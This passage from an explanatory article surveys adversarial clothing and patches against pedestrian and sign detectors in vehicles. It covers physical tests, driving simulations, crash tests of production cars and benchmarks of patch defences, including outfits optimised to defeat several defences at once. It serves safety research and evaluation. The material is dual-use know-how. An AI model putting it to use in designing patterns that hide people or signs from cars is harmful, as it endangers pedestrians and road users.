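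| Parts covered by the pattern | Sequences in which RVT never found the person |
|---|---|
| Upper body | 4.7% |
| Upper body and arms | 5.6% |
| Legs | 21.9% |
| Upper body and legs | 52.0% |
| Upper body, arms and legs | 63.1% |

An optimised shirt without the trousers did hardly better than a random pattern over the whole outfit, which reached 4.7%. The legs may matter more because they swing with each step and produce many events.

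For the physical test, the group printed the pattern on paper, cut it to shape and assembled it into clothes. A fixed event camera recorded people making the same movements in each outfit. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, RVT missed the wearer throughout 74.3% of sequences indoors and 46.0% outdoors. For two sets of ordinary clothes, tested only indoors, the rates were 4.3% and 0%. At a threshold of 0.1, the rates for the adversarial clothes fell to 37.9% indoors and 21.6% outdoors.

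RVT also detected people in ordinary clothes poorly, with an average precision of only 14.5% and 18.0% at the 0.25 threshold. It found them at some point in nearly every sequence, but not consistently throughout. Lin and colleagues tested only the detector they had optimised against, and their pattern was on paper, which folds differently from cloth. Their camera also stayed still, so most of the events came from the moving person. On a moving car, the road, buildings and parked cars would produce events too.

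### What lidar and radar measure

If a lidar's laser pulse returns after a time $t$, the object is $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. For a pedestrian 15 m away, $t$ is 100 billionths of a second. Changing a shirt's colour doesn't affect this time, and a flat print doesn't change the shape that the returning points outline.

Ink can at most change how strongly the cloth reflects a lidar pulse. Most car lidars use near-infrared light, which many dark-looking dyes reflect well, so a contrast that is obvious to the eye may be faint in the lidar data.

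A weaker reflection matters most at long range, where fewer pulses hit the person. Suppose a lidar sends pulses 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically. A person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide reflects about 150 pulses at 15 m but only about 22 at 40 m. Cloth that absorbed the laser light could remove some of those points, but the effect would depend on the material, not on an optimised picture.

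Radar measures distance from the delay of its echo, and speed along the line of sight from a shift in the echo's frequency. Car radars mostly use wavelengths of about 4 mm, which pass through ordinary dry clothing and reflect from the body underneath. Airport body scanners use similar waves for this reason. Printed ink should therefore make almost no difference. Metal film does reflect radar, so the visible-thermal outfit could even return a stronger echo from some directions.

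These limits follow from how the sensors work rather than from tests of patterned clothes. They also concern only what the sensor records. Software can still misclassify a small group of lidar points, and a pedestrian returns a much weaker radar echo than a car.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Some cars and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length $f$ in pixels, a shift of $s$ pixels gives the distance

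$$Z=\frac{fB}{s}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 m apart, a point 15 m away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If the object has identical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels match almost as well as the correct 20. A wrong match can therefore make the object seem to be 20 m or 12 m away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reports this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In a driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle close enough to trigger a response such as braking, though it was actually farther away. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle on a closed test site. Ordinary repeating objects,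 such as fences, can cause the same error without an attacker, according to the announcement.

The announcement describes no test on clothing. A shirt is smaller than the back of a vehicle, and folds make its stripes less regular. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeating pattern inside a small patch had little effect. The software estimated a distance of 7.1 m when the true distance was 7 m, and the patch needed a more elaborate structure to disturb the estimate. But the University of Florida researchers found that a small, carefully placed pattern can be enough, so size alone doesn't rule out an effect from clothes.

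*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) comes closer to a view from the road. A ground vehicle with two cameras mounted 1.8 m high, about the height of an SUV, drove towards two patches, starting 10 m away and stopping at 2 m. But these patches were also flat.

When a car misjudges depth, it still detects an object, unlike in a missed detection. But it may brake too late if the pedestrian seems farther away than they are, or brake unnecessarily if they seem closer.

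### Clothing offered to the public in 2026

The German artist Simon Weckert offers a patterned shirt as a protest against automated video surveillance, particularly a new system at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. Weckert (2026) says in *Digital Camouflage* that he optimised the pattern with the open-source software behind the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues, and tested it against YOLO-based detectors. In his demonstration, the detector marks passers-by as people but not the wearer.

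Weckert publishes no success rate and warns that the result depends on the model, distance, angle and light. He makes no claim about any government system and calls the work "not a promise of anonymity". Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* went further than he did, describing a shirt that AI video systems cannot detect.

A Gizmodo reporter got the same result as Weckert with a detector that runs in a web browser. The detector found people walking far in the background but not the man in front. This check was independent, but it used the same general kind of software. Weckert describes no test with a car's perception system.

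Bill Swearingen, an American cybersecurity specialist, presented his project noRecognition at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. His software generated patterns, tested them on detection software and adjusted them whenever the detector still found something. According to the security company Bitdefender, the search took 31 million attempts.

Swearingen's public test used a car as the object to hide. TechSpot reported that he and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera. The camera recorded the Yaris, but its software logged nothing, although Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge. A car is rigid and much larger than a shirt, so this test can't show whether a person in patterned clothes would go undetected. The camera was also a roadside device, not part of a vehicle with automatic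 braking.

The project's fundraising page shows a possible T-shirt, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", and that he was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. A shirt worn in traffic would need such a pattern, because each passing car may run a different network.

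## From a missed detection to what the car does

A pattern that fools a car's detector endangers its wearer only if the car then fails to brake in time. How late a detection can come depends on the car's speed $v$ and its deceleration $a$. A car that brakes steadily needs $v/a$ seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed while it does so, which gives a braking distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

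Because the speed is squared, a car at 35 mph needs about twice the distance of a car at 25 mph. The next table uses the two decelerations that Wang and colleagues tried in their driving simulation:

| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m |

The car needs some extra distance because a tracker requires several detections in a row before it opens a track. At 30 mph, waiting for four frames at 30 frames per second adds 1.8 m.

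If the detector misses a pedestrian at 60 m but finds them at 30 m, a car at 30 mph can still stop. If it finds them only inside the braking distance, the car can't stop in time but can slow down before hitting them. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ from $x$ metres away hits the pedestrian at $\sqrt{v^2-2ax}$. With hard braking from 30 mph, that is about 17 mph if braking starts 10 m away and 24 mph if it starts 5 m away. A simulation that counts every contact as a collision leaves out this difference in speed, which greatly affects how badly the pedestrian is hurt.

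The misses that matter most therefore happen when the pedestrian is close enough for the detector to normally find them but still far enough away for the car to brake in time. Clothing is usually tested at 2 to 4 m, which is shorter than the braking distance even at 25 mph.

### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks cause misses where they would affect the car's driving. They ran their driving software in SVL, a driving simulator, on a map of San Francisco at noon on a sunny day. The software randomly deleted the sign from frames at the miss rates measured in their videos of printed signs, and the tracker, planner and controller worked with what was left. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line. The group made ten runs for each combination of attack and speed, each from a different starting position.

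Averaged over all distances, the five attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. None of them caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph when the car could handle the unaltered sign. In every case the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to start braking. One attack on YOLOv3, for example, had an average success rate of 53.1%, but at 15 to 20 m the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. A car at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 m from the sign.

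The group then changed the optimisation to take account of the vehicle. In general terms, the new method concentrates on the distances at which a miss can still change the outcome, and gives each apparent size of the sign roughly the weight it has when a car approaches. They applied it to three of the attacks. The table leaves out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs:

| Detector | Frames missed: original / redesigned | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
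|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% / 87.8% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% / 70.4% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The share of missed frames rose by only 17 to 21 points, while the violation rate rose by about 70 points on average. The share of missed frames averaged over all distances is therefore a poor measure of the danger. The redesigned attack caused fewer missed frames overall on YOLOv5 than the original attack did on YOLOv2, but it made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph.

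The effect of the original attacks also depended on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. At this gentler rate, the car has to register the sign from 36 m away, where the detector is less reliable. The claim that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore holds for a car that brakes hard.

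### A T-shirt on a simulated road

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pedestrian. They deleted a simulated pedestrian from frames at the miss rates from their videos with the pasted T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues. The next table gives the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first with the original pattern and then with a pattern redesigned in the same way as the stop signs:

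| Speed | YOLOv2: original / redesigned | YOLOv3: original / redesigned | YOLOv5: original / redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

The average collision rate was about 47% with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. Speed mattered at least as much as the redesign. The original pattern led to a collision in 7% of runs at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph, averaged over the three detectors. The redesigned pattern led to a collision in only 57% of runs at 25 mph.

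The redesigned pattern hardly worked at close range. Within 10 m, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 never missed the wearer, and YOLOv5 missed them in at most 2.6% of frames, so a test 3 m from the camera would have made the pattern look like a failure. It led to collisions because the detectors missed the wearer farther away. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3's miss rate was 32.2% with the original pattern and 88.2% with the redesigned one.

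A rough calculation suggests how missed detections lead to a collision. YOLOv2 seldom detected the wearer of the redesigned pattern beyond 15 m, and detected them in about 66% of frames between 10 and 15 m. At that rate, a tracker that needs four detections in a row would take about 13 frames on average to open a track. At 30 frames per second, a car at 25 mph covers 4.7 m in that time. If the count starts at 15 m, the track opens at about 10.3 m, almost exactly where the car has to start braking. That fits the simulated collision rate of 50%. On this account, the pattern caused collisions by delaying the track, without needing to erase an existing one.

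With only ten runs per cell, some of the differences in the table are probably chance. Between 10 and 15 m, the range that matters most at 25 mph, YOLOv2's miss rates for the two patterns were nearly equal, at 31.3% and 34.2%, but the collision rates were 20% and 50%, or two and five of the ten runs. If the two patterns were equally effective, the probability of a difference in collisions at least this large would be about 0.35 by Fisher's exact test, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

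More seriously, the group gave no collision rate for the same pedestrian in ordinary clothes. They had excluded YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph from the stop-sign test because the car failed at those speeds even without an attack. The T-shirt table includes YOLOv2 at both speeds, with collisions in every run for both patterns. Excluding those results lowers the average collision rate from 82% to 77% for the redesigned pattern and from 47% to 31% for the other. The redesigned pattern still has a much higher rate, but these figures don't show how many of its collisions the pattern caused.

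Several other features of the test probably exaggerate the danger:

- The software pasted the pattern into the footage, so the pattern lost nothing to printing or folds.
- The car had only a camera, so no lidar or radar could correct a missed detection.
- The attacker knew the detector in full.

Drawing the misses at random could bias the result in either direction, because real misses come in clusters. Wang and colleagues wrote that the effect on real driving systems "remains unclear". The result is better read as showing that a pattern on clothing could cause a collision under favourable conditions than as an estimate of how often one would.

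### Shirts in the CARLA simulator

Other researchers have used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that can render pedestrians in altered clothes. *Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt by some of the people behind the ShapeShifter stop signs. They printed a T-shirt that made a detector label its wearer a bird with 98% confidence. The same detector recognised a person without the shirt with 99% confidence.

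When they copied the pattern onto a simulated pedestrian, it still worked, but only from a limited set of camera positions. They then optimised a pattern inside CARLA to cover the whole shirt. With this pattern, the detector output the label "bird" at a greater distance, with 94% confidence. They ran only a detector on the simulated images, so the experiment doesn't show how a car would have driven. Driving software might well brake for a large object in its lane even if the detector labelled it "bird".

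In *Driving into Danger* (2023), Wang, Kuang and colleagues (not the group that ran the stop-sign simulations) put a patch on a pedestrian's clothes to make a car speed up until it hit the pedestrian. They attacked Transfuser, an end-to-end driving agent that combines camera and lidar data and plans the car's path. They optimised the patch directly against the agent's planned positions and control commands, so they did not need to hide the pedestrian from a detector.

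Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues criticise the set-up because the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road facing the car, which made the patch unusually large in the image. The pedestrian also stayed still as the car approached, which they say inflated the patch's effectiveness. Both criticisms are fair because a frontal view of a motionless person is the easiest case for a worn pattern. But people do sometimes stand in a road, for example beside a broken-down car. Their finding that a single stationary pedestrian had no effect doesn't rule out an effect there, because they placed that pedestrian at the roadside and were trying to make the car stop.

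End-to-end driving agents also combine a neural network with ordinary code, which may limit the speed or apply rules based on the car's position and can overrule a wrong output from the network. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore describes tests of patches on three complete, unmodified open-source agents in CARLA, in several places and lighting conditions. The patches were meant to stop or steer the car, and no pedestrian wore them.

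### Two pedestrians in flowered shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried to make a car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They needed a driving agent that obeys real stop signs, but of the 27 ready-made agents they tried, only SimLingo stopped at a real sign and drove on when there was none. All of their driving results therefore come from SimLingo.

They first confirmed that the pattern, a stop sign hidden in a picture of a red camellia, stopped the car when it replaced the face of a real stop sign. It also worked on a pedestrian enlarged until the print was as big as a sign. It failed on a normal-sized T-shirt, so they split the picture between two pedestrians. One stood slightly behind the other so that, from the camera's position, the halves lined up and formed one larger flower.

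The researchers ran the test at a simulated junction after removing its stop sign. The pedestrians either stood still on the pavement or walked beside the car at about its own speed, so the car had to drive slowly. An attack counted as successful only if the car stopped completely while the agent was reporting a stop sign, so stopping for the pedestrians themselves did not count.

With one pedestrian, the car never stopped in ten runs, whether the pedestrian stood or walked. With two standing pedestrians, it never stopped either. The next table gives the results for two walking pedestrians, together with the average number of times per run that the agent reported a stop sign or a pedestrian:

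| On the two shirts | Stops in 10 runs | Stop-sign reports | Pedestrian reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary picture of the flower | 3 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| Flower with the concealed stop sign | 5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |

The car stopped five times with two walking pedestrians and never with one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance ($p$ about 0.03). However, it stopped five times with the adversarial flower and three times with the ordinary one, which is not a significant difference ($p$ about 0.65). Even the difference between the adversarial flower and plain shirts could be due to chance ($p$ about 0.14). The ordinary flower also produced slightly more stop-sign reports than the adversarial one. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the concealed pattern did anything an ordinary red flower would not have done.

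On YOLOv5, the detector the researchers had optimised the pattern against, the adversarial flower produced a false stop sign in 32.57% of test images, compared with 0.66% for the ordinary flower. This advantage seems not to have carried over to the driving agent, although the researchers describe the attack as transferring successfully.

The location may also have helped the attack. Even with no pedestrians and no stop sign, the agent reported a stop sign about six times per run as it approached the junction. An agent already prone to report a sign there is easier to fool than one on an open road, and the group tested only this junction.

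With either flower on the shirts, the agent reported pedestrians much less often than with plain shirts (last column of the table). The researchers take this as one reason the attack worked. It could also endanger the wearers, since a car that mistakes two people for a sign may not plan for them to step into the road. The pedestrians in these runs stayed on the pavement, so the experiment did not test whether the car would hit them if they stepped out.

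### Reflective clothing and production cars

Road-safety organisations run most of the tests on real cars, and they study ordinary clothes. They test automatic emergency braking, a system in many new cars that brakes if a collision seems imminent and the driver doesn't react. Researchers move a dummy across the car's path so that nobody gets hurt if the system fails.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, tested three cars at night. Its researchers varied the street lighting and the clothes on a pedestrian dummy (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips placed as on a road worker's uniform, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See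 People* (2025). All the cars drove at 25 mph.

A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy with the reflective strips in every run, regardless of lighting. The Honda also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that, across all clothing, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, and that neither car slowed down for the strips. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all runs but one.

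These clothes were meant to make people easier to see, not to attack a network. Yet when tested with them, two production cars did not brake at all, which is more than anyone has demonstrated for an adversarial shirt. The high overall collision rates mean that both cars also often failed with ordinary clothes, so the strips can account for only part of the problem.

The American motoring organisation AAA ran a similar test with four other cars. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), each car drove at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed the road at walking speed. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, and the cars used dipped headlights at night without street lighting. When a car gave a warning, the driver lifted their foot from the accelerator but did not brake. The table gives the number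 of runs out of five in which the car avoided the dummy:

| Car | Day: ordinary / high-visibility | Night: ordinary / high-visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 / 5 | 1 / 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 / 4 | 4 / 5 |

High-visibility clothes made almost no difference at night over all four cars, which avoided 12 of 20 collisions with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. The Accord seems to be an exception. At night it avoided two of five collisions with ordinary clothes, but it gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothes. That difference could easily be chance ($p$ about 0.44), but it is in the same direction as the institute's much more consistent result for another Honda. The same clothes thus had different effects on different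 cars, as adversarial patterns do on different detectors.

AAA's measurements also suggest roughly how far away a production car needs to detect a pedestrian. By day, the Accord began to brake about 11 to 12 m from the dummy and came no closer than 2.4 m. That corresponds to an average deceleration of about 7 m/s², close to the 6 m/s² in the simulation. At night, the Camry warned the driver when the dummy was 20 to 24 m away and braked at about 13 m. To interfere with this system at 25 mph, a pattern would have to work somewhere in that range. The redesigned T-shirt pattern that worked mainly beyond 15 m might disrupt the warning but leave the car enough time to brake.

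In one night-time run, the Accord braked late, starting only 5.9 m from the dummy, and hit it at 17.5 km/h instead of 40 km/h. In two others, it never reacted and hit the dummy at full speed. All three runs count the same in a table of avoided collisions.

Research on adversarial clothing concentrates on whether the detector finds the person, but the Tesla's daytime results show that detection alone doesn't guarantee braking. When the dummy wore ordinary clothes, the car gave a warning in all five runs, at 24 to 27 m, but never applied its emergency brakes. In three runs it slowed enough to avoid the dummy because the electric motor slows the car when the driver releases the accelerator. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothes, the warnings came slightly later, but the car applied its emergency brakes in all five runs and avoided the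 dummy in four.

Darkness is still a bigger problem for these systems than any clothing. When AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models at night in 2019, none avoided the dummy in any run. The newer cars avoided a dummy in ordinary clothes in 60% of runs. Anyone testing an adversarial pattern at night would have to subtract the many collisions that happen without it.

### Attacks on commercial cars

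Security researchers who tried published sign attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars found much lower overall success rates than the original papers had led them to expect. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location once the camera has recognised it, and keep it even if later frames miss the sign. An attack that fools the detector only from certain distances then achieves little, because one good view may be enough for the car to register the sign.

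This protection works less well for pedestrians. A sign stays where it is, so an earlier detection still gives its position. A pedestrian seen two seconds ago may have walked nearly 3 m, and the car needs new detections to know where they are now. The low success rates of sign attacks on commercial cars are encouraging, but we can't assume that attacks using clothing would fail as often.

There appears to be no published test of adversarial clothing on a production car with its own detection and braking systems, so everything known about how cars respond to such clothing comes from simulation. In one of the nearest experiments, Cao and colleagues drove a real car towards a person wearing a patch, but they ran a research detector on the video and did not test the brakes. The University of Florida researchers got a reaction from a real vehicle's perception system, but they projected their pattern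 onto another vehicle instead of putting it on clothing.

Such a test would not be hard to set up. AAA's dummy already crosses the road on a remote-controlled platform in two sets of clothes, and a third set could carry a printed pattern. The test would also need clothes with a random print of similar colours to separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of an ordinary picture, which the flower experiment could not do. Five runs per set would reveal only a very large effect. If a car always avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes, it would have to hit the patterned dummy in at least four of five runs for the difference to be significant. With 20 runs per set, six collisions would be enough.

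### What engineers in the industry think

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 people who work on automated driving at one unnamed car company to judge academic research on testing. The 17 papers presented included *Driving into Danger*. The practitioners found it highly relevant because they had seen similar problems in their own work. The colour of clothes can make perception software miss part or all of a person, for instance when the clothes blend into the background. The practitioners already study how colour and appearance affect detection.

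They were thus interested in ordinary clothes that happen to cause missed detections, and they treated the adversarial shirt as a way to find such cases. This is a reason to take the research seriously other than fear of an attacker. A pedestrian in a grey coat on a grey road is far more common than one in an optimised pattern, and a fix for detecting the grey coat might also help with the pattern.

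The practitioners were more sceptical about another paper, whose attack changed pixels throughout the camera image to mislead an end-to-end system. They doubted that a real camera would ever record such images. A pattern printed on clothes partly avoids this objection because it is physically in front of the camera, but a pattern that researchers only paste into images or onto a simulated body does not fully avoid it.

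Before the presentation, five practitioners had also rated twelve open questions about testing for importance and urgency. The question of how to check a simulation's credibility and deal with the gap between simulation and reality came third, with 4.2 points out of 5. It ranked behind how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that such tests are complete. These views come from a single company, and the practitioners gave no figures for how often clothing makes their software miss someone.

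## Defences, and why clothing is harder to stop than a patch

To defend a detector, engineers can use software that finds and covers patches in each image, or that filters the image before the detector processes it. They can also train the detector on attacked images, or have the car compare the detector's output with earlier frames and other sensors. Researchers developed most of these defences to stop patches. As recently as April 2026, the defence paper *The Unseen Adversaries* described physical patches as small posters or stickers, although patterned clothes can cover most of the body.

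### Finding the patch and covering it

Some defences use a second network to find the patch. SAC outlines the patch, completes the outline and removes the pixels inside, while NAPGuard draws a box around it. Other defences look for statistical signs of a patch. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, meaning unusually varied pixel values, and repaints them to match their surroundings. PAD looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings or respond differently to image compression. *PAD* (2024) notes that this difference in compression may weaken once a patch is printed on paper, because the camera records it together with the rest of the scene.

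*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine such defences on 11 detectors, with patches pasted onto people in photographs. The table gives average precision (AP) for people under attack, so a higher number means better protection:

| Defence | AP under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | 60.9 | 44 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 459 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | about 30 s |
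| NutNet | 76.5 | 71 ms |

NutNet, which flags areas that do not fit what a generative network has learned from clean images, gave the best protection. But on the researchers' hardware, none of the nine defences was fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second, which delivers an image every 33 ms.

In the benchmark's photographs of printed patches, PAD did worse than many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. A defence that makes this error could itself hide a pedestrian from the car. SAC had trouble with unfamiliar patches. Against Wu and colleagues' patch, AP with SAC was only 4.2, but it rose to 71.3 after the researchers retrained SAC on a wider collection that did not include this patch.

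With NAPGuard in place, AP was about the same against one method for making natural-looking patches as against T-SEA, at 81 and 79. NAPGuard raised AP by only 8 points against the natural-looking patches, compared with 43 against T-SEA, but the natural-looking patches were much weaker to begin with, so the smaller gain may not mean they are harder to defend against.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated kind can hide a given object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws evenly spaced lines across the image. For each side of every line, it blanks out everything on that side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. Some of these partial images contain none of the patch, so if the detector finds the person in one of those, nothing printed on the patch can prevent it.

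This proof held for only 12% to 23% of objects, depending on the detector and the image collection, when the patch covered 1% of the image and could lie on the object itself. AP on clean images fell by about one point. An earlier certified method, DetectorGuard, only raises an alarm, and it raised false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images. At 30 frames per second, even the lower rate would mean a false alarm about every 2.4 seconds on average.

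### What a mask leaves of the wearer

Xiang and colleagues assume a single patch that leaves part of the object visible. If someone wears a patterned shirt and trousers, any part of the image that excludes the pattern also excludes nearly all of the person. SAC and NAPGuard face the same problem. Even if they located the clothes perfectly, removing the clothes from the image would leave only a head, two hands and a pair of shoes, making the person much harder to detect.

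The benchmark contains an early sign of this. When patches were larger, its defences located them more accurately, but the detectors being protected found fewer people. The researchers left printed clothes to future work.

Stating a patch's size as a share of the image also obscures how much of a pedestrian it can cover. In a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 1% of the area is a square 144 pixels wide. With the hypothetical camera from the distance example, a pedestrian 15 m away is only 113 pixels tall and 33 wide. A full outfit would cover most of that person but take up far less than 1% of the image.

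### Filtering, and what happens when the patch grows

A filter can help without removing the pattern completely. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Both also damage ordinary images. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, Mu (2024) tested both on dashcam videos. On clean frames, LGS lowered mean AP from 0.46 to 0.38, and strong compression lowered it to 0.41. Under attack, LGS raised mean AP from 0.22 to 0.30, while compression hardly helped.

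Feature norm clipping (FNC) works inside the detector. A network represents each region of an image as a list of numbers, and adversarial patches tend to produce unusually large ones, which FNC caps. Because FNC works without assuming a patch size, researchers can use it to test whether size alone matters.

The October 2025 study *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* describes such a test on INRIA photographs with Faster R-CNN. The smallest patch was one fifth as wide as the diagonal of the person's bounding box, or about 35 cm on someone 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide. At that size, the FNC defence kept average precision above 53, compared with 37.3 without a defence. The researchers then enlarged the patch in steps to one and a half times that width, about 53 cm on the same person.

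FNC held up at every size against patches optimised on the undefended detector, with AP above 60 for the larger ones. It failed only against large patches from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the patch with FNC in place. AP dropped quickly as adaptive patches grew, and at the largest size the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

### Training the detector on attacked images

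Adversarial training changes the detector's weights instead of the image. The software searches for changes that mislead the detector, then trains the detector to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $y$ for the correct boxes in image $x$, and $\delta$ for a change from the permitted set $\Delta$. The loss $L_d$ is high when the detector's boxes are wrong. $\Delta$ determines what the detector learns to withstand. Most earlier work permitted only faint noise over the whole image, with each pixel value changing by at most a few steps out of 255.

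Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined this faint noise with stronger patches on the objects. Their software divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that affects the detector's error most. They tested Faster R-CNN digitally, with attacks optimised against each finished detector. The table gives AP for people:

| Changes in the training images | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
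|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected squares and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against patterned clothes. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch width in a related version, AP against AdvTexture fell from 50.8 to 24.6. Faint noise can cover the whole body without hiding it, but they suspect that a large patch, like a large mask, hides so much of the person that the detector has too little left to learn from.

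The method lowered AP on clean INRIA photographs only from 96.2 to 95.4. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, ten hours more than an existing method that uses only faint noise. The method adds no computing time in the car, because only the weights differ. The researchers ran the detector on four videos of real adversarial clothes and report that it found the wearers in most frames, but they give no detection rate.

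### One outfit against nine defences

The October 2025 study also tested nine defences on clothes. Its researchers optimised one outfit against three versions of Faster R-CNN together: the undefended detector, one with adversarial training on faint noise, and one with FNC. The other seven defences played no part in the optimisation. The table compares this "combined" outfit with a random pattern and with an outfit optimised only against the undefended detector. A good defence has a high AP and a low attack success rate (ASR):

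| Defence | Digital AP: random pattern | Digital AP: combined outfit | Physical ASR: outfit for undefended detector | Physical ASR: combined outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 0.2 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 93.7 | 11.1 | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| FNC (clips large signals) | 89.1 | 3.7 | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| LGS (dampens sharp detail) | 89.2 | 1.2 | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| IDBD (masks by entropy and sharpness) | 88.3 | 0.8 | 25.0% | 69.5% |
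| SAC (removes the patch) | 48.5 | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| APE (clips signals in suspect areas) | 88.3 | 0.4 | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| UDF (adds a protective frame) | 73.3 | 1.7 | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi (repaints varied areas) | 88.7 | 17.2 | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard (finds the patch) | 87.4 | 0.6 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped the outfit made for the undefended detector, but an outfit optimised against the trained detector succeeded in 76.6% of frames. A defence can therefore look nearly perfect until somebody designs clothes against it. To do that, an attacker would need to know which defence a car uses or optimise against several likely ones, which is how the combined outfit was made.

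For all four outfits in the study, physical success rates were exactly the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defence, probably because the defences detected no patches. In the digital test, though, SAC nearly halved AP for people in a random pattern, perhaps because it removed parts of harmless clothes. A car with such a defence might be worse at detecting people in ordinary patterned shirts than a car without one.

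Li and colleagues argue that digital tests of a defence are sufficient, because printing and filming usually weaken an attack. That may be true for judging the overall level of protection, but not for choosing between defences. Jedi had the best digital result against the combined outfit but only the fifth-best physical one, while IDBD was among the worst digitally and second-best physically.

The physical test included no ordinary clothes, so it can't show how often the defences themselves caused a miss. That matters most at longer range. The clothes became less successful against most defences as the wearers moved away, but not against adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the trained detector's weakness with small objects. A car that uses that detector to resist patterned clothes might therefore detect other distant pedestrians later.

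### Separating fine detail from broad shapes

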